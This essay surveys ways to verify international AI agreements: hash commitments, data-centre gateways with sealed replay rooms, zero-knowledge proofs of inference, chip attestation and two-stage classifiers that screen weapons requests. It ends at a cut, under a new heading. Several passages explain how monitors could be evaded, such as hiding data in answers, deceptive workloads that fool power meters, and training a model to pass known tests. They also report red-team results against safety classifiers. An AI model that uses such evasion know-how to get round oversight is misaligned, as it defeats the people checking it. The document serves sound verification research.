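An inspector checking a rule on AI computing has to find out what a computer did, perhaps weeks earlier and among billions of other calculations, whereas a company that screens DNA orders only has to check what the customer sent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that much of the inspector's task is the same whatever the rule. The inspector has to identify which models, data and code the host used, so that someone can run tests on them.

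### What an inspector would need to know

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. During training, often on thousands of specialised chips, a program adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), published by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that a host might have to prove: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model in use is the one that passed certain tests, or that training is following agreed code and data.

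Governments might care about training because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. An inspector could check part of such a rule without reading the host's code or data, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer text requests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the connections could carry answers but not the updates needed for a large training run. The inspector would not learn which model was running.

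A test result matters only if the host goes on using the tested model. The host could commit to a model's weights on the day of the test, and later checks could show that it was using the same weights to answer customers. These checks would not show that the test was good. Baker and colleagues say that deciding which technical rules reduce a danger is a separate problem.

The host has good reasons to hide all of this material. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the code and training data show how to build another. The requests contain customers' private conversations. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work.

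Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into three parts, which resemble the three claims a monitor may have to support. The host must show that its declared computing follows the rules and that its known data centres do no undeclared computing. Someone must also check that the host has no hidden data centres, which equipment inside the known ones cannot do.

### Declaring everything in a sealed envelope

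In most designs, the host commits to a complete record now and opens parts of it later. Arms-control researchers developed this approach for lists of nuclear sites. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear facilities at the start of disarmament talks, but the declaration would also be a list of targets if the talks failed. A committee of the US National Academies had suggested in 2005 that cryptography could help with this sort of problem. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applied the idea to warhead stockpiles. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) adapted it to North Korea.

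In the simplest version, the host hashes the whole declaration and gives the inspector the hash, but the host can then prove what it wrote only by revealing all of it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten use a tree of hashes instead. The host hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which is the only one it gives the inspector. To reveal one entry, the host shows the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The inspector recalculates the hashes from that entry to the top and checks that the result matches the hash it was given, without seeing any other entry.

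In this scheme, a grid covers the map of North Korea, with points about a mile apart. This gives 151,200 points, each with its own place in a tree 18 levels deep, although only 100 to 200 real sites are expected. The entry for an empty point commits the North Koreans to declaring that nothing is there. If the Americans suspect a particular place, they send its coordinates and the North Koreans open that entry. If it lists a site, inspectors will visit in due course. If it lists the place as empty, a special inspection follows, and finding a weapon there would prove the original declaration false. This check can expose a hidden weapon only if the Americans suspect the right place.

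*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends this to a continuous record, or "passport", for each warhead. Whenever the host moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other side a commitment to the details and a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can change an earlier entry undetected. The commitments do not show which warhead they concern, or even how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, each side picks some of the other's commitments and asks to see certain fields, such as the location.

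Opening one field can reveal others, so the parties have to consider what can be inferred from each answer as well as what it contains. In Perry and Zhukov's example, Russia asks about one American entry and learns that it records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The answer also includes the link to the previous entry, and Russia can then infer from the treaty's rules that the warhead was already at Pantex.

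They also plan for honest mistakes. If the rules allow a Russian warhead 72 to 80 hours for a train journey but a blizzard delays it by a day, Russia cannot prove that it kept to the rules, so it marks the entry as an exception and explains the delay. The Americans can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission. Since neither country fully trusts the other's hash functions, the system uses one from each and joins the results, so a cheater would have to break both. The team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

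A commitment stops the host from changing its record but does not make the record true. Perry and Zhukov assume that each country's internal warhead database is accurate because keeping a false one would be risky. In a data centre, the inspector can instead have equipment record the traffic directly.

### Following one request

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed such equipment. Their gateway sits between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. Cankaya describes how it could fit into a complete inspection system in a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026). If a customer asked a chatbot a question, the two designs together would work like this:

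1. The question arrives encrypted. A server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it and passes it through the gateway.
2. A network tap in the gateway hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without knowing which packets belong to which question. The gateway also standardises incidental details, such as timing, that could carry hidden messages.
3. The model answers, and the answer leaves through the same gateway, which hashes it too.
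4. The inspector receives the hashes and nothing else. The host gets an identical copy and recalculates them to confirm this.
5. The host stores the original question and answer, with an index showing which hashes cover them.
6. Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random and sends them into a sealed room at the data centre, over a link that carries data only one way.
7. The host supplies the original data for those hashes, the model and the settings it used. Computers in the room check that the data match the hashes, then run the model again and compare its answer with the recorded one.
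8. The computers check whether the work was training or inference, whether the model was on an approved list and whether the customer was using it for something forbidden.
9. If the computers agree, a verdict leaves the room. If all is well, it might only list the hashes they checked. If not, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The host fails outright if it cannot produce data that match a hash. If the replayed answer differs from the recorded one, the host may have lied about the computation, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the room produce different results, the room releases no verdict. The last two outcomes lead to an investigation, which Cankaya leaves for governments to define.

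The gateway is meant to make it infeasible for the host to send out useful results from a secret computation, though it doesn't stop the host from running one. Replaying samples provides a second check. If the declared work was real, it used most of the chips' time, leaving the host little for anything else.

All this depends on the gateway being the only way in or out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that monitors will watch who enters the data centre and what equipment they touch, and that sensors will detect radio and sound signals from the servers. This is a form of managed access that uses guards and cable inspections as well as cryptography. They also acknowledge that a dishonest host could still hide significant amounts of data in ordinary-looking answers, because replay is not yet exact enough.

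For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of original traffic a year, or about 45,000 large hard drives. The drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre. The inspector might have to store another 200 petabytes of hashes. Hashing more packets together would reduce this, but the sealed room would then have to replay more work for each challenge. Larger groups also protect privacy, because if a very short answer were hashed by itself, someone could guess it and check the guess against the hash, as with short pieces of DNA.

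The risk to customers' privacy may matter more than the price of the drives. For as long as the agreement required, a company would have to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The inspector would never see most of them, but a thief might steal them or a domestic court might order the company to hand them over.

Businesses have a milder version of the same problem when they pay another company to adapt or run a model and cannot see whether that company did the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that divides the model's layers into blocks. The company commits to the data passing between blocks, and the customer can later have any block checked.

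### Why 3,200 checks can be enough

The sealed room can replay only a tiny share of the traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a host that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. Each check has a 0.999 chance of missing the misreporting. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss it is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the inspector has about a 96 per cent chance of catching the host. With 1,000 checks the chance would be 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it would be 99.995 per cent.

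The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so the inspector needs no more checks for a huge data centre than for a small one. Repeating the checks also makes detection more likely. A host that misreported one record in 10,000 would have a 73 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round of 3,200 checks, but only a 4 per cent chance over ten rounds.

However, Cankaya's draft estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of that is 17 million. If only 1,000 requests in a day broke the rules, and each request had its own record, the chance that 3,200 checks would include even one of the 1,000 is about 1 in 5,300. Random sampling can therefore detect a large training run or misuse on an industrial scale, but it would almost certainly miss one person asking for help with a weapon.

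The formula also assumes that a false record always fails the check and a true one always passes. If replay wrongly failed one honest record in 1,000, an honest host would have about three mismatches in 3,200 checks. A host misreporting 0.1 per cent of its records would have about six, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Cankaya recognises that a mismatch does not show whether fraud or a fault caused it, and wants the parties to test the system for typical errors before they rely on it.

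Readers of the draft worried more about step 8, where AI programs would judge what a computation was for. Those judgments would also produce false alarms, and inspectors who got used to dismissing alarms could miss real violations. One reader pointed out that training is harder to replay than inference, because each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready, but the same reader thought such audits would give the most ambiguous results.

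### Avoiding a chip that both sides have to trust

After three decades, warhead specialists have no accepted way to convince both sides that a complicated electronic device can be trusted. Cankaya takes this as a reason to stop looking for one. In the draft, each side trusts only its own computers, and the parts that both must trust are simple enough to inspect.

The most important of these is the optical splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that the light in one divides between them. It has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The inspector supplies the device that calculates the hashes, and the host distrusts this device because it handles secret traffic. A splitter on the device's output gives the host the same signal that the inspector receives, so the host would see if the device sent anything except the correct hashes.

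The signal could still carry hidden information in its timing or in the light itself, so the host receives the hashes on its own equipment and resends them as a new signal. Because the host could alter the hashes at this step, another splitter sends a copy back to the inspector's device for comparison.

The gateway also needs random numbers, for example to replace labels that the sender of a packet could otherwise choose. Neither side may pick these numbers alone, so each side's device commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

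The draft calls for at least three separate computers in the sealed room, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They should have different hardware, software and suppliers, so that they are unlikely to share a flaw. Splitters send all three the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers match. Replaying a large model requires fast AI chips that are too complicated for anyone to vet. A small trusted computer therefore gives these chips the question but not the recorded answer, so a compromised chip cannot simply copy it.

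Even a fault can release information. The inspector's computer in the room has access to the host's secrets, and it could be built to give a wrong answer on purpose. The answers would then not match, so there would be no verdict, and its absence would give the inspector one bit of information. The designers cannot remove this bit without hiding failures from the inspector. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate. A warhead barrier needs a limit on the number of tests for much the same reason.

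This arrangement replaces one very hard problem with several easier but still difficult ones. Someone still has to guard, power and program three computers that belong to rivals without creating a new leak. Cankaya notes that even a few bits leaked from the sealed room could matter, since it handles weights and customers' data. But the room may be as small as three server racks, so the parties could guard it much more strictly than the rest of the data centre.

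### Six layers of evidence

Cankaya and colleagues developed their gateway from one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues had described. Baker and colleagues based their analysis on published research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. In their view, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a host that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

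| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy log of what it ran | Most detailed evidence | Hard to secure, and depends on suppliers that one side may distrust |
| Network taps | Separate devices record traffic and compare it with the host's declarations | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware near the chips |
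| Analogue sensors | Power meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers re-run some declared work | Can work with existing chips | Needs trusted computers and unproven methods |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
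| National intelligence | Governments use their own sources | May not need the host's cooperation | Hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest but are the hardest to filter. An engineer in an interview might mention anything, whereas the output of a sealed room can be limited to an agreed verdict. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblowing to be narrow in scope and kept from the public.

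Part of the chip layer already exists. Some of Nvidia's AI chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs code out of the chip owner's sight and can attest to which code ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that using this feature to verify AI work for a regulator or treaty still requires research and development. The secret keys it relies on are put into the chip at the factory, so both governments would have to trust the manufacturer.

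Recent measurements have weakened the case for using power meters alone. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a record of power use would fail to rule out, as a fraction, β, of the machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia's A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter could miss more computing than the machine's entire declared capacity. They also found a deceptive workload that hid at least 41 per cent. When the inspector could re-run the declared work under the tightest restrictions they considered, β fell to 0.059. Power meters can therefore be useful as a check on such re-runs, but they are a poor substitute for them.

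### A neutral data centre or a locked box

Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly build and guard a separate, neutral "mutually verified" data centre where neither could see the other's data. The host's data centres would produce commitments, using either the chips' trusted execution environments or network hardware. The host would then send encrypted data to the neutral centre, which would check the data against the commitments, run the tests and release only the results. The inspector could keep some tests secret so that the host could not train a model specifically to pass them.

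A shared centre means fewer places to guard, but the host's secrets must be sent there, even if encrypted. Cankaya prefers a room in each data centre so that no confidential data leave the site. That would mean many more rooms, and a leak from any of them could be serious. The draft leaves the choice open, and I expect governments to decide it at least as much on politics as on engineering.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), instead proposes putting the inspector's machinery beside the AI chip. The AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could see everything going in and out. The processor could combine reports from many chips into a single signed claim, for example that training a model used less than a certain amount of computing, without giving the exact figure. If anyone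 tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run that had passed an agreed limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might need an update every few months to keep the AI chip working, and that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the rules. Enforcement would be useful against a state that was willing to cheat and accept the punishment, but it would also give whoever controls the updates a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

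These designs differ mainly in how much they rely on trusted hardware. Petrie and colleagues' design needs a processor and an enclosure that rival states would both accept, so they propose open-source designs and a monitored supply chain. Cankaya's design exists largely because such hardware may be impossible. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

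### How soon could any of this work?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues, writing the same year, warn that the three technical layers "will likely be circumventable" until research and infrastructure make substantial progress.

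These statements are compatible, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports. The Oxford estimate is a forecast that depends on a large effort, and according to its own table, states could not verify such rules if they began today. RAND warns of what would happen if states relied on the technology before that effort had succeeded. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had been more pessimistic about one component, mutually trusted computing infrastructure, which they called "a tall order".

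By late 2026 the effort had begun on a small scale. Amodo is building a pilot system that uses network taps and replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Such published trials are rare for warhead barriers.

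The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 million bits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single fast data-centre link, and say the system needs testing on real hardware. They have reason to think it can go faster, because other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at full speed, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 network devices to capture and timestamp trading data. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. Nobody has yet shown that the taps, the duplicate computers and the sealed room work together against a determined opponent.

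Political commitments are weaker still. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were requesting research, not binding their companies to accept inspections. The Beijing summit in May 2026 produced a US-Chinese dialogue on AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that Beijing announced it as a formal outcome while Washington had issued no matching statement. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from both countries, still called for more research and testing to find arrangements that both sides could accept.

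### What came from warheads and what is new

Cankaya's draft cites two warhead barriers, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for the sealed room. Princeton's warhead test also had the inspector make a late random choice, and earlier inspection systems used one-way links, physical guards and limits on the number of answers.

The biggest technical difference is that computers can copy data exactly. Unlike a repeated measurement of a warhead, a stored record of network traffic will produce the same hash years later. Inspectors can therefore collect commitments first, decide afterwards which records to examine, and use a replay to test the host's account of what happened. They can also give identical data to several computers and compare the results from rival machines instead of having to agree on one machine.

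The same flexibility makes the monitoring harder to limit. The AVNG could check only three things about plutonium and lost its data when the power went off. An AI host would keep its records for months or years, and Cankaya wants the sealed room to run new screening programs on old records as rules change and methods improve. This would help inspectors find violations that earlier programs missed, but also let them search for things nobody had agreed to look for. The draft suggests that the trusted computers could check that both the host and the inspector had signed a program before running it. A new search would then need the host's consent, but not that of the customers whose conversations it would examine.

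## Cryptographic proofs of what a computer ran

A zero-knowledge proof could partly replace Cankaya's sealed room without giving the inspector's computer access to secrets such as the model's weights. The host runs the model and makes the proof on its own equipment, and the inspector checks the proof on an ordinary computer. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had to adapt this idea to neutrons and warheads, but an AI model is already a set of numbers, so it doesn't need that step.

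The host first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then has to prove that those weights produced a particular output, a claim that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here W is the weights, x the prompt, r a random seed that the host did not choose, and y the answer. F is the exact procedure for running the model, including how to round each number, how to pick each word and when to stop.

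### Turning a model into equations

Most of F is multiplication and addition, which the host can write as equations in whole numbers. Some functions, such as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities, are awkward to write this way. For these, the two sides agree on a table of valid inputs and outputs, and the host proves that every pair it used is in the table. Solberg's system makes about 108 billion of these lookups to prove a 4,096-token answer (a token is a word or part of one).

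The inspector could never check so many steps one at a time. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a method called sumcheck that reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. Suppose the host has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 4 and 7 and claims that they add up to 19. The formula

f(a, b) = 3 + a + 2b + ab

gives those four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1, but it also has a value for any other a and b. The proof goes like this:

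1. The host adds f(a, 0) and f(a, 1), which gives 8 + 3a, and sends this expression. The inspector checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 8 and 11, add up to 19.
2. The inspector picks a at random, say 4. The expression then equals 20, so the host has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 20.
3. The host sends f(4, b) = 7 + 6b, and the inspector checks that 7 + 13 = 20.
4. The inspector picks b at random, say 5, which gives 37. The host uses its commitment to prove that f(4, 5) really is 37.

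A host that claimed a total of 20 would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false expression and the true one agree for at most one value of a. Sable has about 2¹²⁴ possible values to choose from, so there is practically no chance that the two expressions agree at the chosen value. In practice the random choices come from a hash of everything the host has sent so far, so the host can make the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

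Sumcheck alone does not hide the data. The value 37 depends on the committed numbers, and an inspector who collected enough such values could work out those numbers. A zero-knowledge version masks these values with random numbers. Sable has no masks, and Solberg estimates that secret weights could be worked out from about 20,000 of its proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

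### The cost of proving an answer

In 2024 the zkLLM system took almost 15 minutes to generate a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the typical overhead of such proofs at a thousand or more times the original computation.

The newest systems need much less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the AI company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

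| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Length | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | About 59 seconds alone, or 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Checking time | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 50 times Solberg's own software, about 90 times a faster alternative |
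| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

By default, a FlashProve proof shows only that one token was the model's top-ranked token after the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. A Sable proof covers every token the model generated and the rule for stopping. FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short.

According to Xia and colleagues, the start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on one GPU for a model with 31 billion parameters, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. FlashProve reaches about 17 tokens per second when it proves a single request. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable currently limits the text to 16,000 tokens.

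Solberg calculates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, which is cheap for an audit. But a company that proved every answer would need dozens of times as many GPUs. Proving a random one in 1,000 would take only about 7 per cent more GPUs at FlashProve's lower rate, though the company would have to commit to all its answers before it learned which ones to prove.

FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Each commitment covers about 16 million requests, because it keeps the weights hidden for only a limited number of proofs.

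### Why honest reruns differ

These proofs need exact arithmetic, but AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order of addition then affects the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

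GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. The results differ only slightly, but when two words are almost equally likely, that can change which one a language model picks. Every word after that may then change too.

Sable and FlashProve avoid the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which behaves slightly differently. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg's version ranked the same next token first as the original did 86.3 per cent of the time. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. The effect on useful work may be smaller, since two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on two benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics.

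A company could serve the ordinary model and prove the whole-number one, but their outputs would sometimes differ, and an honest company would then have no valid proof. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a missing proof also leaks information, because whether a proof can be produced depends on secret calculations inside the model. The sealed room leaks a bit in the same way when it fails to release a verdict.

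Song proposes checking the floating-point calculation itself instead. The company runs its usual software and commits to the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. It then proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within an agreed rounding error. Each check starts from the block's committed inputs, so errors do not build up from one block to the next. In tests on 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations, no honestly computed result fell outside the limits.

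Sampling misses small amounts of cheating. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computing and still pass. The default is 315 samples, 105 from each of three groups, so a company that skipped half the work in one group would pass with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵. A hash picks the samples, so the company could keep trying until it got a lucky set, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give it only a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing. To catch a company that skipped a tenth of the work with similar confidence, Song would need 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computing. The prototype is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

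### Proving a training run

Training is much harder to prove than inference, just as it is harder to replay. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a training run is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex than inference.

Most progress has been on fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model. One common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step of this kind for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that needs 16.8 seconds per step in its smaller configuration. A run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove, but the final proof is 4.1 MB and a laptop can check it in about 0.2 seconds.

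Neither system proves the training of a large model from scratch, which is what the parties to a treaty would most want to limit. Even if a proof required only a thousand times as much computation as the training itself, proving a 90-day run on the same equipment would take almost 250 years.

Proving something about the finished model takes far less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses a type of test and an acceptable range of scores. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, so the developer cannot train the model to pass them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

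The amount of computing needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took, because the proof does not cover the training. An inspector could use the proof to check a limit on what a model can do, if the test measured those abilities well, but not a limit on how much computing was used to train it.

### Checking only part of the work

Anchuri and colleagues have the inspector check a path through the network instead of having the host prove every step. The host commits to the weights and the activations, which are the values that each artificial neuron produced when the model ran. The inspector picks a random neuron in the last layer and checks that its value follows from the weights and the neurons that feed into it. The inspector then picks one of those neurons and does the same, and so on back to the input.

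The method follows a whole path through the network because checks on isolated neurons worked badly. When the host had used the wrong model, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the later layers, so a random check near the input would probably miss them. The path method takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and it reliably detected substituted models in experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B.

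The method assumes that two models with very different outputs also have very different activations. It is a reasonable way to catch a company that quietly serves a cheaper model, especially if customers make many checks. It is much weaker against a host that tampers with a language model's answers in other ways, a problem Anchuri and colleagues leave open. It also shows the inspector some of the weights and activations, so it is not zero-knowledge.

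An inspector can check a training run by replaying randomly chosen parts of it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that pay someone else to train a model. The provider commits to the model's state at regular intervals. A committee then picks some intervals, repeats the training and compares the gradients, the numbers that determine how each step changes the weights.

Honest reruns give slightly different gradients, so Su and colleagues measured the differences across ten GPUs and used them to set a limit on how far a rerun may differ. With the same training settings, fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest checks failed. With other settings and GPUs, the failure rate averaged 0.055 per cent and reached 1.1 per cent in the worst case. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the audit. If each of 100 intervals had a 1.1 per cent chance of failing,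 an honest provider would fail at least one about two times in three, or about one time in 20 at the average rate.

The method increases computation by only 14.3 per cent and caught every attack in the tests, but it checks only for cheating that shows up in the gradients. It also depends on most of the committee being honest and on the provider losing a deposit if caught. The committee can repeat the work only if it has the training data and the model, so rival governments could not use the method as it stands.

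*Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, which keeps a model's weights secret by replaying selected blocks of the model in a trusted execution environment on the provider's premises. AFTUNE divides models into blocks because large ones don't fit in the protected memory. The customer sees only whether the results match to within a floating-point tolerance.

### Trusting the chip instead

Attestation is a fast way to confirm which code a chip loaded, without a proof or a replay. When a program starts in a trusted execution environment, the chip hashes the code and signs the hash with a secret key. An inspector can then check the signature, but has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security.

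The technology has other weaknesses besides the need to trust the manufacturer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current chips have limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically handle them. In a treaty inspection, that attacker could be the government that owns the data centre. Current versions of the technology are also generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

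### What a valid proof leaves open

Cryptographic proofs remove much of the difficulty warhead inspectors have with their instruments. The inspector does not need to trust the host's computer or software, because a false claim will fail the check however the host made the proof. Only the checking program has to be correct, and the inspector can study it for as long as necessary. FlashProve has two checkers, a fast one and a slower one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The two agreed on every test proof, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the published protocol, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

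A cryptographic proof shows only that the host ran the program the parties chose and got the stated result. If that program is a filter for dangerous requests, the host can prove that it ran the filter on a particular conversation and that the result was "safe". The proof would still be valid if the filter had wrongly passed a dangerous request.

A proof also doesn't show what else the host was running. Song writes that the claim is "not about which GPU executed what", only that the host has a record of a valid computation. The host could have made that record later or on another machine. Razzaq reports that Anthropic hopes regulators could use provable inference to confirm that hardware is serving customers, to support rules on the pace of AI development. Inspectors would then also have to know which chips the host had and how much of their time the proven work took. They would have to monitor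 the GPUs that make the proofs too, since those could also train a model.

The host could even prove that it had computed genuine answers to questions no customer had asked. Network taps could show which answers left the data centre. The AViD account says that evidence from inside a data centre is probably not enough against a government that controls the building. It says that outside measurements, such as power use, are harder to manipulate in some ways, although they give a much rougher picture of what the chips are doing.

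## AI use: flagging catastrophic requests without exposing ordinary conversations

AI companies already filter live conversations for dangerous requests, usually without a proof or a sealed room. A chatbot has to read a question to answer it, so the company's computers normally have the text in readable form. An information barrier can only limit which people read the text, how long the company keeps it, and whether a government or anyone else can use it later.

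### Classifiers that check every exchange

The filter is usually a classifier, an AI model that judges whether a question or an answer is dangerous. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block, and trains the classifier on artificial examples based on those rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

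This version has two stages, neither of which requires a person to read anything. While the model writes an answer, a simple formula called a linear probe calculates a danger score from the model's activations. The probe averages its score over recent words so that one odd word does not trigger the second stage. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

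Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so false alarms affected at most one request in 2,000. Scientists probably get a disproportionate share of the false alarms, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

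Missed requests are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests real traffic contains. Cunningham and colleagues instead offered testers rewards for getting detailed answers to eight weapons questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
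|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest system clearly uses much less computing power, but the evidence that it is harder to defeat is weaker. If testers found vulnerabilities at random, at the same rate as in the third system, 198,000 attempts would still have had a nearly even chance of producing no more than one. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would have been about 12 per cent. No tester got all eight answers out of the newest system at the required level of detail. Experts outside the reward programme had done so with the third system, though with substantial effort.

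OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage only checks whether the conversation is about biology. A biologist's ordinary work would therefore regularly reach the second stage.

### A threshold that the company can rewrite

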